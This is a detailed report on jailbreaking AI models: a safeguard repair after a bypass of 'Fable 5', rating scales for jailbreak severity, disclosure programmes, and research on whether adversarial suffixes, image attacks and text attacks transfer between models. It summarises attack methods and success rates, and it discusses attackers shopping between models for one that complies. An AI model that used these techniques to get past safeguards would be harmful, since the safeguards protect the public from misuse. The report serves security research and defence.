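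Other outside findings were more favourable to Anthropic. The company says researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on Fable 5 within the scope of its July test. However, a model with strong safeguards overall can still have a narrow gap like the one Amazon found.

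### What the repair achieved and what it cost

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets answers only to requests in this margin is unlikely to help an attacker. Anthropic puts all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in this category. It distinguishes them from universal jailbreaks and from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour.

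A wider margin makes a jailbreak more likely to be minor, but it also blocks more legitimate work. Fable 5 had a much wider margin than any earlier Anthropic model, and Fortune (2026) reported at the model's launch that Anthropic expected to block some benign requests.

The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past the classifier, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Whether that matters depends on whether Anthropic is right about the quality of those answers. The 99% figure also covers only the technique in the report, which Anthropic had when it trained the classifier, so it doesn't show how well the classifier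 would block a modified version.

Anthropic acknowledges that the repair caused more refusals of harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but its statement doesn't include a figure. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained about the model's restrictions before the suspension. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, so the user usually gets an answer from a weaker model instead of no answer. Outsiders can't judge whether the repair was worthwhile without knowing how many harmless requests are affected. If the bypass really was minor, the repair may have done more harm than the flaw. These results describe the safeguards of mid-2026, and Anthropic has since released newer versions, including Claude Fable 5.2.

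### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

Assessors rate a jailbreak on four things:

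- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, including weaker AI models.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability gets a zero.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
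- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score.

Capability gain and ease of weaponisation involve different kinds of expertise. If a jailbreak produces an attack that would impress a professional hacker, but only after a skilled prompt writer has spent days retrying, it has a high capability gain but is not easy to weaponise. Inaccurate output lowers the capability gain. If a jailbroken model produces many supposed vulnerabilities and an expert has to pick out the real ones, the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

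The assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, the assessor rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessor can raise the provisional level but not lower it. One reason to raise it is that the jailbreak has already revealed a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak rarely works. Other reasons are that no quick repair exists, or that the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when an attacker combines it with other known weaknesses.

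The same jailbreak can also be rated at different levels over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Jailbreaking a model to find it then, when no other tool could, would have provided a large capability gain. Every scanner now detects it, so the same jailbreak producing the same answer would be CJS-0.

The moving baseline keeps developers from spending time on jailbreaks that offer attackers nothing new, but somebody has to keep measuring what other tools can do. If the developer measures this alone, it effectively grades its own failures, as Anthropic did with the Amazon report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the scale but want developers to publish detailed criteria and let researchers appeal to an independent expert.

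### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Like the CJS scale, it covers cyber jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares the framework to CVSS, the standard system for rating ordinary software vulnerabilities, and describes it as strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft.

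The framework has four components, each scored from 0 to 3. The table gives Tom's Hardware's descriptions of the lowest and highest scores for each component.

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | Attack capabilities similar to those of the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for only one specific action or target | Works in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without a redesign |
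| Ease of deployment | A highly knowledgeable person has to steer the model | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes heavy spending, privileged access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look up the technique and use it |

Capability gain and scope together measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. Assessors add the two results to get a final rating from low to critical, but capability gain sets a minimum and maximum that limit how far the other scores can move the rating. A jailbreak with zero capability gain may still be harmful, but the developer should handle it through normal procedures, such as platform policies and standard cybersecurity ratings.

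Tom's Hardware's descriptions don't make clear how to score a complete bypass of a weak model's safeguards when the model is no better at hacking than existing tools. The capability gain could be 0, because the attacker gains nothing new, or 3, because the model performs as if it had no safeguards. Zero would be the sensible score, since the framework is meant to measure what an attacker gains.

The framework is provisional. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the ratings before then. According to Kumari in *Explained*, the Forum also plans to test version 1.0 against different jailbreaks.

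### Rating the Fable 5 bypass: an illustration

The scores below are illustrative and unofficial. The first column follows Anthropic's account, in which the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models. The second assumes the technique could unlock most of what Mythos 5 can do, as the government may have feared.

| Component | Anthropic's account | The government's presumed concern |
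|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 3 |
| Capability scope | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of discovery | 2 | 2 |
| Simple total, out of 12 | 5 | 8 |

The last three scores are guesses, and they are the same in both columns so that only capability gain differs. The technique revealed several vulnerabilities, but finding a flaw and showing how to exploit it are closely related tasks, so a scope of 1 seems reasonable. The technique was not public, which rules out a 3 for ease of discovery, but Amazon's researchers had found it no later than three days after the launch, so it may not have been very hard to find.

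If the scores were simply added, the two accounts would be only three points apart, but the rating's ceiling and floor make the difference much larger. On Anthropic's account, the ceiling keeps the bypass at the lowest rating however easy the technique is to find and use. Even if the other three scores all rose to 3, for a total of 9, it would still rank below the bypass the government may have feared, which totals 8. On the government's presumed account, the floor would keep the rating above the lowest level even if the other three scores were zero.

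The outcome therefore depends on capability gain, which researchers could test by giving the bypassed Fable 5 and several other models the same unfamiliar programs, each with serious unpublished flaws, and the same amount of help. If only Fable 5 found the hardest flaws, the capability gain would be above zero. If the others found just as many, Anthropic's account would be much stronger. The true score might also be 1 or 2, if the technique unlocked only part of the model's ability.

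People who agree on a bypass's score could still disagree about how to respond. Anthropic says it will start work on temporary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks. Its draft does not specify the severity level at which a government should restrict a model. According to Kumari, Microsoft recommends judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data or automated actions, rather than by the jailbreak technique alone. A bypass that is trivial in a chatbot could be serious in an agent that can change a company's records.

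### How researchers report jailbreaks and developers repair them

Someone who finds a jailbreak needs a safe way to tell the developer. After the suspension, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform where companies receive reports of security flaws. The programme doesn't pay for reports, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it unusually open. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement. They can also tell other affected developers, and publish the findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic.

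The rules are much stricter for jailbreaks that involve chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI offer rewards for these only to researchers they have accepted into their programmes and who have signed an NDA. Under Anthropic's agreement, researchers need the company's consent to disclose even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Developers have good reason to keep a working weapons jailbreak secret, but much less reason once they have fixed it.

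Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from responding, because a written record of a known risk could later help show negligence. Both men look for jailbreaks, so they have a stake in the issue, but their account of the programmes is specific enough for others to check.

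A developer who receives a report of a jailbreak has to reproduce it, rate its severity and choose a repair. Retraining a classifier is often a good place to start. The developer should then test the repair on reworded versions of the jailbreak and on harmless requests that resemble it. Otherwise, the repair may block the reported wording but leave the weakness in place, or block far more legitimate work than the developer intended.

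Google has argued that disclosure programmes don't suit jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, noting that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from only a few examples. The Fable 5 case partly supports them. Anthropic trained and released a classifier against Amazon's technique in less than three weeks, but it also led to more refusals of harmless requests.

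### When several developers share a flaw

If a jailbreak transfers, fixing one model does not protect the others. Suppose the customer who got secret sauce recipes from two restaurant chains' assistants reports her method to only one chain. If that chain fixes its assistant and publishes an explanation, anyone who reads it can get the other chain's recipe.

Coordinated disclosure is meant to prevent this. The finder, or an organisation acting for them, tells every affected developer at the same time and agrees to keep the details private for a limited period, so that the developers can fix the flaw before the finder publishes it. Without the time limit, a slow developer could keep the flaw secret indefinitely.

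Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has taken reports of software vulnerabilities, arranged repairs among the affected companies and published advisories afterwards. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that the non-disclosure agreements in jailbreak reward programmes don't clearly allow a researcher to warn a second company about a jailbreak that also works on its model. They want exceptions for warning other developers and governments.

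The Frontier Model Forum offers a partial solution. Its *Progress Update* describes procedures for sharing information about jailbreaks and other weaknesses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want member companies to use this channel heavily and publish how much they use it. They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, grade them consistently, notify every affected developer and pay the finders. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's existing process. The tool is at an early stage, and taking part is optional for developers.

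The severity scales may not give shared flaws enough weight. 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI systems, uses a formula that raises a jailbreak's score when it affects more companies. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives it as:

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

V is the share of companies affected, M is the share of models affected, R is the share of harmful subjects the technique works on, and F is the average quality of the output. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak scores 6.95 out of 10 if it affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and has an average output quality of 80%. If it affected only one company and two models, it would score about 5.2.

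This formula has the opposite weakness, because it has no term for what an attacker could already get elsewhere. Under the CJS scale and the Forum's framework, a flaw shared by several models could lower the rating. If the same jailbreak works on five companies' models, each company could argue that its model adds nothing to what attackers can get from the other four. All five might then rate the jailbreak as unimportant, although together they have made a dangerous ability widely available. Assessors could avoid this by comparing a jailbroken model only with tools that would remain available after every affected company fixed the flaw.

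Even good coordination has limits when a flaw affects open-weight models, because their developers can release repaired versions but can't make anyone stop using the old ones. Keeping the details private would give companies that run their own models time to repair them, but publishing the details afterwards would still help anyone attacking an old copy.

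## Does a bypass found on one model work on others?

A bypass found on one model sometimes works on others. Published success rates for transferred bypasses range from zero to almost 90%, partly because researchers use "transfer" to mean different things. In one set of experiments from 2024, the same search method worked on every model the researchers attacked with it, but the inputs it found for one model failed on almost all others.

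### Prompts, techniques and methods

Suppose the customer who got one restaurant chain's secret sauce recipe moves on to other chains' assistants. She first pastes in the exact message that worked. If the assistant refuses, she writes a new message with the same framing. If that fails too, she starts over, sending variations until something works, as she did with the first assistant. The first step tests whether the exact prompt transfers, the second whether the technique does, and the third whether her method of finding prompts does.

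An attacker can reuse an exact prompt on a second model without extra work, and its developer may see only one request before the harm is done. But an exact prompt is also the easiest thing to block once someone reports it. Starting again may take hundreds of requests to the new model, which account monitoring can detect, but the wording is different each time, so a filter for known prompts won't help.

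### Suffixes found on open models

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, tested whether exact prompts transfer between models. They used three small open-weight models, Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B and Guanaco 7B, to search for suffixes that worked on many harmful requests and several models at once. They then tried those suffixes on commercial models whose parameters they could not access.

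Their introduction gives success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. Schneier relayed separate figures for the two OpenAI models, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) gives over 85% for GPT-3.5 and over 45% for GPT-4. It also gives over 45% for Claude-1, so the 2.1% probably applies only to Claude-2, as in Schneier's account.

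The same suffixes worked on most attempts against one commercial model and on about one in fifty against another. If the figure for Claude-1 is right, the rate also differed more than twentyfold between two generations of the same company's model. Zou and colleagues report that Claude never produced those answers without the suffixes, so even the 2.1% success rate was due to them.

Meade and colleagues (2024) found that such suffixes are far from universal. The 2023 rates are also a poor guide to current models. When Xu and colleagues later searched for attack strings directly against newer models, the search failed completely on three of them, so there would have been no working prompt to transfer from those models.

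### Images that worked on one model

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text. One component turns the image into numbers, a connector converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. An attacker can therefore adjust an image's pixels instead of a request's wording.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether such images transfer, using more than 40 open-weight models. For each attack, they looked for one image that made harmful answers probable across a whole set of requests, by minimising:

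L(image) = −Σₙ Σₘ log p_m(harmful answer n | harmful request n, image)

The sums run over every request n and every attacked model m, so the total gets worse if the image fails on even one request or model. Claude 3 Opus then scored how harmful and helpful the resulting answers were.

The researchers used the same method to optimise images against 30 models, one at a time. Every image jailbroke its target model within 500 steps, whether or not the language model inside had received safety training. None of the images worked on any other model, even one with the same vision component or the same language model.

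Optimising an image against several models at once did not make it transfer to other models. The researchers optimised one image against each of three groups of eight models, and each image worked on all eight models in its group but on none outside it. Finding an image that worked on eight models took about as many steps as finding one for a single model, so success on a varied group is poor evidence that an input exploits a weakness common to all models.

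Schaeffer and colleagues then tested transfer between closely related models. They took four models built from identical components, one of which was trained on only part of the data used for the other three. An image optimised on that model raised the harmfulness score on the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model itself. In another test, they optimised an image on a model after one pass through its training data and tried it on later versions of the same model. By the end of the third pass, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% for a model that wasn't attacked.

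Bypasses had no effect on one model built from the same components as its relatives but trained in two stages instead of one, even when the researchers developed them against eight of those relatives together. For the other models in this family, a bypass developed against eight relatives scored nearly the maximum on the model left out.

An attacker who first collected many near-copies of a target model could therefore make an image jailbreak that transfers to it. Few people have near-copies of a closed commercial model, but anyone can download several versions of a popular open-weight one. Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible, and their failed search could not prove it.

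### Images that reached other models in 2026

By October 2026, researchers were reporting much higher rates. In *Jailbreak Connectivity*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built images on the open-weight model Qwen3-VL 8B and tested them on two other open-weight models and two commercial ones. They compared these images with those from two earlier methods, FORCE and FigStep. FORCE is designed to make images depend less on features specific to the source model, and FigStep writes the harmful request as text inside the image. The table shows the share of harmful requests that drew a prohibited answer.

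| Target | Zhang and colleagues' images | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 8B | 70.01% | 66.14% (FORCE) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.56% | 74.62% (FORCE) |
| GPT-5.6 | 41.94% | 17.25% (FigStep) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.05% | 19.71% (FigStep) |

The images built to transfer worked on 74.56% of requests to Qwen3-VL, the model used to make them, slightly below their success rate on Gemma.

However, the search for these images relied on data from each target model. The researchers first collected the target's responses to other jailbreak images and trained two small classifiers on them, one to predict whether the target would answer at all and the other to predict whether an answer would be harmful. The search then favoured images that scored well on both. An attacker who copied this approach would have to query the target many times before trying the finished image, which gives the developer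 a chance to notice.

Information about the targets made a large difference. Without the classifier that predicts refusals, the success rate fell to 39.32% on InternVL and 55.62% on Gemma. Without the classifier that predicts harmful answers, it fell to 54.85% on InternVL and 54.04% on Gemma. Zhang and colleagues don't report results with both removed, so the experiment doesn't show how well their images would work with no information about the target.

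The FORCE results may be better evidence on that point. According to the paper, FORCE adjusts how the image uses the source model's features and does not learn from the target models' answers. Its images still worked on about two-thirds of requests to InternVL and three-quarters of those to Gemma. If the paper's description is complete, blind transfer between open-weight models is now much more achievable than the 2024 experiments suggested.

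The two studies also had different goals. Schaeffer and colleagues wanted one image that worked for many requests, while most of the 2026 images targeted a single request. A universal image is harder to transfer, but one made by Zhang and colleagues still worked on an average of 34 out of 40 unseen requests on Qwen3-VL and 22 out of 40 on InternVL.

The commercial models' averages also cover 13 categories of very different severity, including financial advice, legal opinions and health consultations as well as malware and physical harm. On GPT-5.6, the images worked on 59.83% of financial requests but only 20.56% of requests about illegal activity. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 65.58% and 29.90%. So these results are compatible with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for weapons or cyberattacks on GPT-5.6 Sol.

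### Text prompts moved between models

Xu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of text prompts. They used each of their 13 attacks to write prompts for four source models: DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. They then sent the prompts to three open-weight targets, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. The transfer rate is the share of prompts that worked on the target, including prompts that had failed on the source. The transfer ratio compares the two models:

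transfer ratio = success rate on the target / success rate on the source

If an attack works on 60% of attempts against the source and 30% against the target, the ratio is 0.5.

The table shows both measures, averaged over the pairs of models. The fourth column is recalculated as the average transfer rate divided by the average success rate on the four source models in the study's main test. The last column shows how evenly each attack works across models, using a measure explained below.

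| Attack | Transfer rate | Published ratio | Ratio of averages | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search guided by token probabilities (LLM-Adaptive) | 43.42% | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Persuasive rewording (PAP) | 35.83% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Request hidden in another task (ReNeLLM) | 32.25% | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Multi-turn conversation (ActorBreaker) | 30.59% | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
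| Rewriting with a library of strategies (AutoDAN-Turbo) | 30.00% | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Repeated rewriting (PAIR) | 28.37% | 1.34 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Reordered text (Flip) | 22.92% | 1.32 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Translation (MultiJail) | 19.15% | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| Code completion (CodeAttacker) | 18.04% | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Splitting the request (DrAttack) | 11.42% | 2.62 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Variations on human templates (GPTFuzzer) | 7.84% | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
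| Random changes (Best-of-N) | 4.08% | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Ciphers (CipherChat) | 3.73% | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

Three attacks have a published ratio above 1, which suggests that their prompts work better on other models than on the source. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the sources being better defended than the targets. That can happen for a particular pair of models, but averaging the ratios exaggerates the effect. Suppose an attack works on 2.5% of attempts against one source and 50% against another, and the prompts from each source work on 10% of attempts against the target. The two ratios are 4 and 0.2, which average 2.1, even though the prompts worked much less often on the target than on the sources overall. DrAttack fits this pattern, since it worked on only 2.5% of attempts against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the recalculated column, every attack works less often on other models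 than on the source.

Five of the attacks (translation, ciphers, code completion, reordered text and persuasive rewording) need no feedback from the model under attack, so the source model has little or no influence on the prompt. "Transfer" is therefore a slightly misleading word for them, and their transfer rates mainly measure how vulnerable the three target models are.

None of the targets is a closed commercial model. The results show that text prompts often transfer to small and medium-sized open models, but not how well they would work against a system protected by classifiers.

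### How evenly an attack works

The concentration index measures whether an attack's success is spread across models or limited to a few. Xu and colleagues adapted it from a measure that economists use for market concentration. If αᵢ is the attack's success rate on model i, then:

index = Σᵢ (αᵢ / Σⱼ αⱼ)²

The index is the sum of each model's squared share of the attack's total success. With ten models, it is 0.10 if the attack works equally well on all of them and 1 if it works on only one. Dividing 1 by the index gives the equivalent number of equally vulnerable models, which is about nine for ActorBreaker (0.11) and about six for LLM-Adaptive (0.16). LLM-Adaptive succeeded in at least 91% of attempts against six models and in at most 5% against the other four.

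The researchers calculated the index from their main test, in which they ran each attack separately against every model. It therefore measures how well a technique or search method carries over to other models, while the transfer rate measures how well finished prompts do. This difference explains why LLM-Adaptive has the highest transfer rate but is among the most concentrated attacks. Three of the four models that resisted it were leading closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the transfer test included no such models.

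The index also doesn't measure how often an attack works, so it is useful only alongside the average success rate. An attack that succeeded in 1% of attempts against each of the ten models would get a perfect 0.10. Ciphers and LLM-Adaptive both have an index of 0.16, although their average success rates are 27.42% and 57.65%.

### Techniques shared by several models

FAR.AI's July 2026 test also shows how much two companies' weaknesses overlap, because every model faced the same jailbreaks. Of the red-teamer's 500 combinations, 385 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so at least 116 must have been universal on both:

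385 + 231 − 500 = 116

At least half of the combinations that broke Gemini also broke Grok, though not necessarily in the same domain. But none was universal on the Claude and GPT models, so a large overlap between two models does not mean a jailbreak will work on a third.

Timm and colleagues also measured each technique's contribution by subtracting the success rate of jailbreaks without it from the rate for jailbreaks with it. They highlight three techniques that raised success across models and domains, and three that helped with only some. A developer would get more protection by defending against the broadly effective techniques first.

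This comparison covers only the weaker models, those on which FAR.AI had found universal jailbreaks. The six techniques were also chosen as examples from a set of 67, so they are a poor basis for estimating how many techniques work broadly.

Timm and colleagues reworded public jailbreaks for their test because, they say, the mechanism behind a jailbreak carries over better than its published wording. This is plausible, but it was an assumption rather than a result. Testing it would require running the published and reworded prompts against the same models.

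### Large models to small ones

Cai and colleagues studied transfer in an unusual direction, from large models to very small ones, for use in defence. If a jailbreak written for a large model also works on a tiny one, a developer could test each incoming prompt on the tiny model first.

The researchers used three automated attacks to write 30,000 prompts for 50 harmful aims, targeting Llama 3 70B, Qwen1.5 72B and Phi-3 Medium. The attacks were optimised suffixes, PAIR and AutoDAN, which produces prompts that read more like ordinary language. The researchers ran the prompts on six models with 125 million to 1 billion parameters and used the classifier Llama Guard 2 to label the answers as safe or unsafe.

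They count a transfer as successful only if the prompt worked on both models, so their transfer rate isn't comparable with Xu and colleagues' figures. If 50 of 100 prompts worked on the source model, 30 on the target and 20 on both, their rate would be 20% and Xu and colleagues' would be 30%.

The measured rates varied widely with the attack and the small model. Generating more answers to each prompt made little difference. This is unsurprising because the rate is an average over answers, so extra answers make it more precise but don't systematically raise it.

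When the researchers generated 20 answers per prompt, ordinary questions almost never led to an unsafe answer, while many of the suffix jailbreaks led to at least a few. The suffixes may not have caused this difference. The researchers compared the jailbreaks with harmless questions rather than with the same harmful requests without the suffixes, which a tiny model with weak safety training might answer anyway. The missing comparison doesn't matter for detecting harmful prompts, but it makes the experiment weaker evidence that jailbreaks transfer between models.

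In the resulting defence, the tiny model drafts 20 answers, and Llama Guard 2 checks them together with the prompt. If at least four of the 20 (more than 15%) are unsafe, the system refuses the request before the large model processes it. If the drafts were independent, the system would catch about 89% of prompts that produce unsafe answers 30% of the time, but only about 13% of those that produce them 10% of the time, so the defence depends on fairly strong transfer.

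The defence let through an average of 32.4% fewer jailbreaks than Llama Guard 2 reading only the prompt. The reduction was 57% for optimised suffixes but less than 8% for AutoDAN. It accepted 98% of harmless prompts, the same as Llama Guard 2 alone. It detected jailbreaks in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, whereas waiting for the large model's full answer and checking that took more than five minutes in the slowest case.

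An attacker could evade this defence with a jailbreak that works on the large model but not on the tiny one. Cai and colleagues think this would be hard because the models divide text into tokens differently, but many jailbreaks already fail to transfer without being designed to. An encoded request might evade the defence, since the tiny model has 125 million parameters and probably can't decode it, so it would draft harmless nonsense.

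### Claims of wider transfer

Two broader claims from 2026 should be treated as unverified until someone publishes a test of them. The first, from an interview with the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, is that jailbreaks found on small open models also work on frontier systems, the most capable models available. The second is that a single technique works on every model.

The claim about small models is plausible in a limited form. Suffixes developed on small models worked on leading commercial models in 2023, and Zhang and colleagues' images worked on nearly half of the requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro, though their method also used Gemini's own responses. Neither result shows that someone could develop a jailbreak entirely on a small model and use it reliably against today's best-defended systems.

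Whether one technique works on every model depends on how often it must succeed. In Xu and colleagues' main test, against each of ten models, ActorBreaker succeeded in at least 25% of attempts and hiding the request in a code-completion task succeeded in at least 28%. No attack reached 30% on all ten. A claim about every model would also have to cover untested and unreleased models.

### When another model complies anyway

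An attacker doesn't need any bypass to transfer if a different one works on a different model. Timm and colleagues warn that people whom one model's safeguards stop could "shop around" for another that will help. Suppose someone takes a harmful request to several models, and model i complies with probability pᵢ. If the outcomes are independent, then:

P(at least one complies) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

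If three models comply 1%, 2% and 60% of the time, the chance that at least one complies is about 61%, assuming they comply independently. That assumption hardly matters here, because the chance can't be lower than the weakest model's 60%. Halving the weakest model's rate would cut the chance to about 32%, while halving the rates of both stronger models would reduce it by less than one percentage point.

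Safeguards on stronger models still matter, because a weakly guarded model may also be less capable, and its answer may be wrong or too vague to use. The help an attacker can get depends on the most capable model they can get to comply. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its refusals, so an attacker has access to at least what those models can do. Safeguards on a leading closed model restrict access to whatever it can do beyond that, and they protect less as open models catch up.

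Attackers could also combine models, asking a well-guarded model for the difficult parts of a project that look harmless on their own and a weaker one for the openly harmful parts. The well-guarded model would then contribute to the harm without anyone having bypassed its safeguards.

Companies also find it hard to detect someone who moves between models. An account with fifty refused requests may look suspicious to one developer, but the next developer sees a new customer making a first request. Members of the Frontier Model Forum share information about jailbreaks, which helps them defend against known techniques but doesn't automatically identify the person using them.

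The same problem can arise within a single product. Some applications send each request to whichever of several models is cheapest or available, so a user who gets a refusal may get an answer by asking again. Testing each model separately would show which is weakest, but not how often the application sends it harmful requests. The operator could reduce the risk by using the same input and output classifiers for all its models, so that protection doesn't depend on which one answers.

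## Why do some bypasses transfer and others not?

A bypass may not transfer even between models in the same family. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used a small Llama 2 chat model to search for suffixes that bypass restrictions, then tried them on six other models. The suffixes worked on 96.1% of requests to a Mistral model, but on only 1.4% of requests to a larger version of the same Llama model.

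Researchers have two main explanations for such differences. One is that a jailbreak transfers when it is strong and both models represent text in similar ways. The other is that a search can fit a jailbreak so closely to the source model that it fails on other models. The evidence supports parts of both, but neither accounts for how strongly the target model refuses to begin with, which may explain much of the gap between the Mistral and Llama models.

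### Strength and success

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested whether jailbreaks transfer better between similar models. They used 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and collected ten responses from each model to each prompt. The StrongREJECT judge scored each response from 0 to 1.

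They summarised the ten scores, s₁ to s₁₀, in two ways:

strength = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

success = the highest of s₁, s₂, …, s₁₀

Suppose nine responses to a prompt score 0 and one scores 0.9. The strength is 0.09 and the success is 0.9. The prompt nearly always fails, but someone who sends it ten times gets a harmful answer. If all ten responses scored 0.5, the strength would rise to 0.5 and the success would fall.

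For nearly one prompt in five, one response scored 0 and another scored 1. A researcher who collects only one response from each model could therefore easily record a transfer that rarely happens or miss one that happens often.

Ten responses may also be too few. In a February talk about this work, Angell (2026) said that ten was nowhere near enough to catch rare harmful answers.

### How alike two models are

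Researchers can't compare two models' activations number by number, because different models hold lists of different lengths and the same position in each list can mean different things. Angell and colleagues instead compared which prompts each model places close together. They ran 10,000 harmless instructions through every model and recorded the activations about four-fifths of the way through its layers. For each instruction, they listed the 100 others with the nearest activations. The similarity of two models is then:

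similarity = neighbour links found in both models / neighbour links found in at least one

For example, take four prompts about pancakes, bread, trains and buses, and list only the nearest neighbour of each. In one model, pancakes and bread are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are trains and buses. The other model differs only in that the nearest neighbour of trains is bread. Three links from a prompt to its nearest neighbour appear in both models and five appear in at least one, so the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6.

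With 100 neighbours per prompt, a similarity of 0.28 means that two models have about 44 neighbours in common for a typical prompt. If the neighbours were random, they would have about one in common.

Angell and colleagues used harmless instructions so that the measure would not simply detect similar refusal training. But they chose to read the activations at the depth that best predicted transfer, so the measure may fit these 20 models slightly better than new ones.

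### What the model pairs showed

Angell and colleagues compared twenty models in all 380 ordered pairs, with one model as the source and the other as the target. For each pair, they checked how well a jailbreak's strength on the source predicted whether it worked on the target. A jailbreak counted as working if at least one of its ten responses scored 0.5 or more. Their measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen jailbreak that worked on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that failed, with ties counting as half. Suppose two jailbreaks that worked on the target had strengths of 0.8 and 0.3 on the source, and two that failed had strengths of 0.5 and 0.1. The jailbreak that worked is stronger in three of the four comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

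No highly similar pair of models showed weak transfer by this measure, while some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. High similarity therefore looks nearly sufficient for transfer among these models, but it isn't necessary. Angell described the overall correlation as loose.

The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that it strengthens with size. This is weak evidence for a trend, because only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The six form only 15 pairs, since the researchers averaged the two directions of transfer within each pair.

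The AUROC measures whether the jailbreaks that work on the target are the ones that were strong on the source, not how many work. It could be near 1 even if only one jailbreak in a hundred worked on the target. It also depends on the mix of requests, because models answer some of the 313 more readily than others. If every model answers the mildest requests and refuses the worst, the AUROC will be well above 0.5 even for two models with no particular weakness in common. That could explain some of the strong results for dissimilar pairs. Comparing only jailbreaks of the same request with each other would remove this effect.

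A later version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports that persona-style jailbreaks transferred far more often than ciphers. Xu and colleagues found a similar difference between persuasive rewording and ciphers. The first paper attributes the difference to ordinary language using representations that models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of particular models. A simpler explanation for much of the difference is that some models can't read the cipher.

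### Making one model more like another

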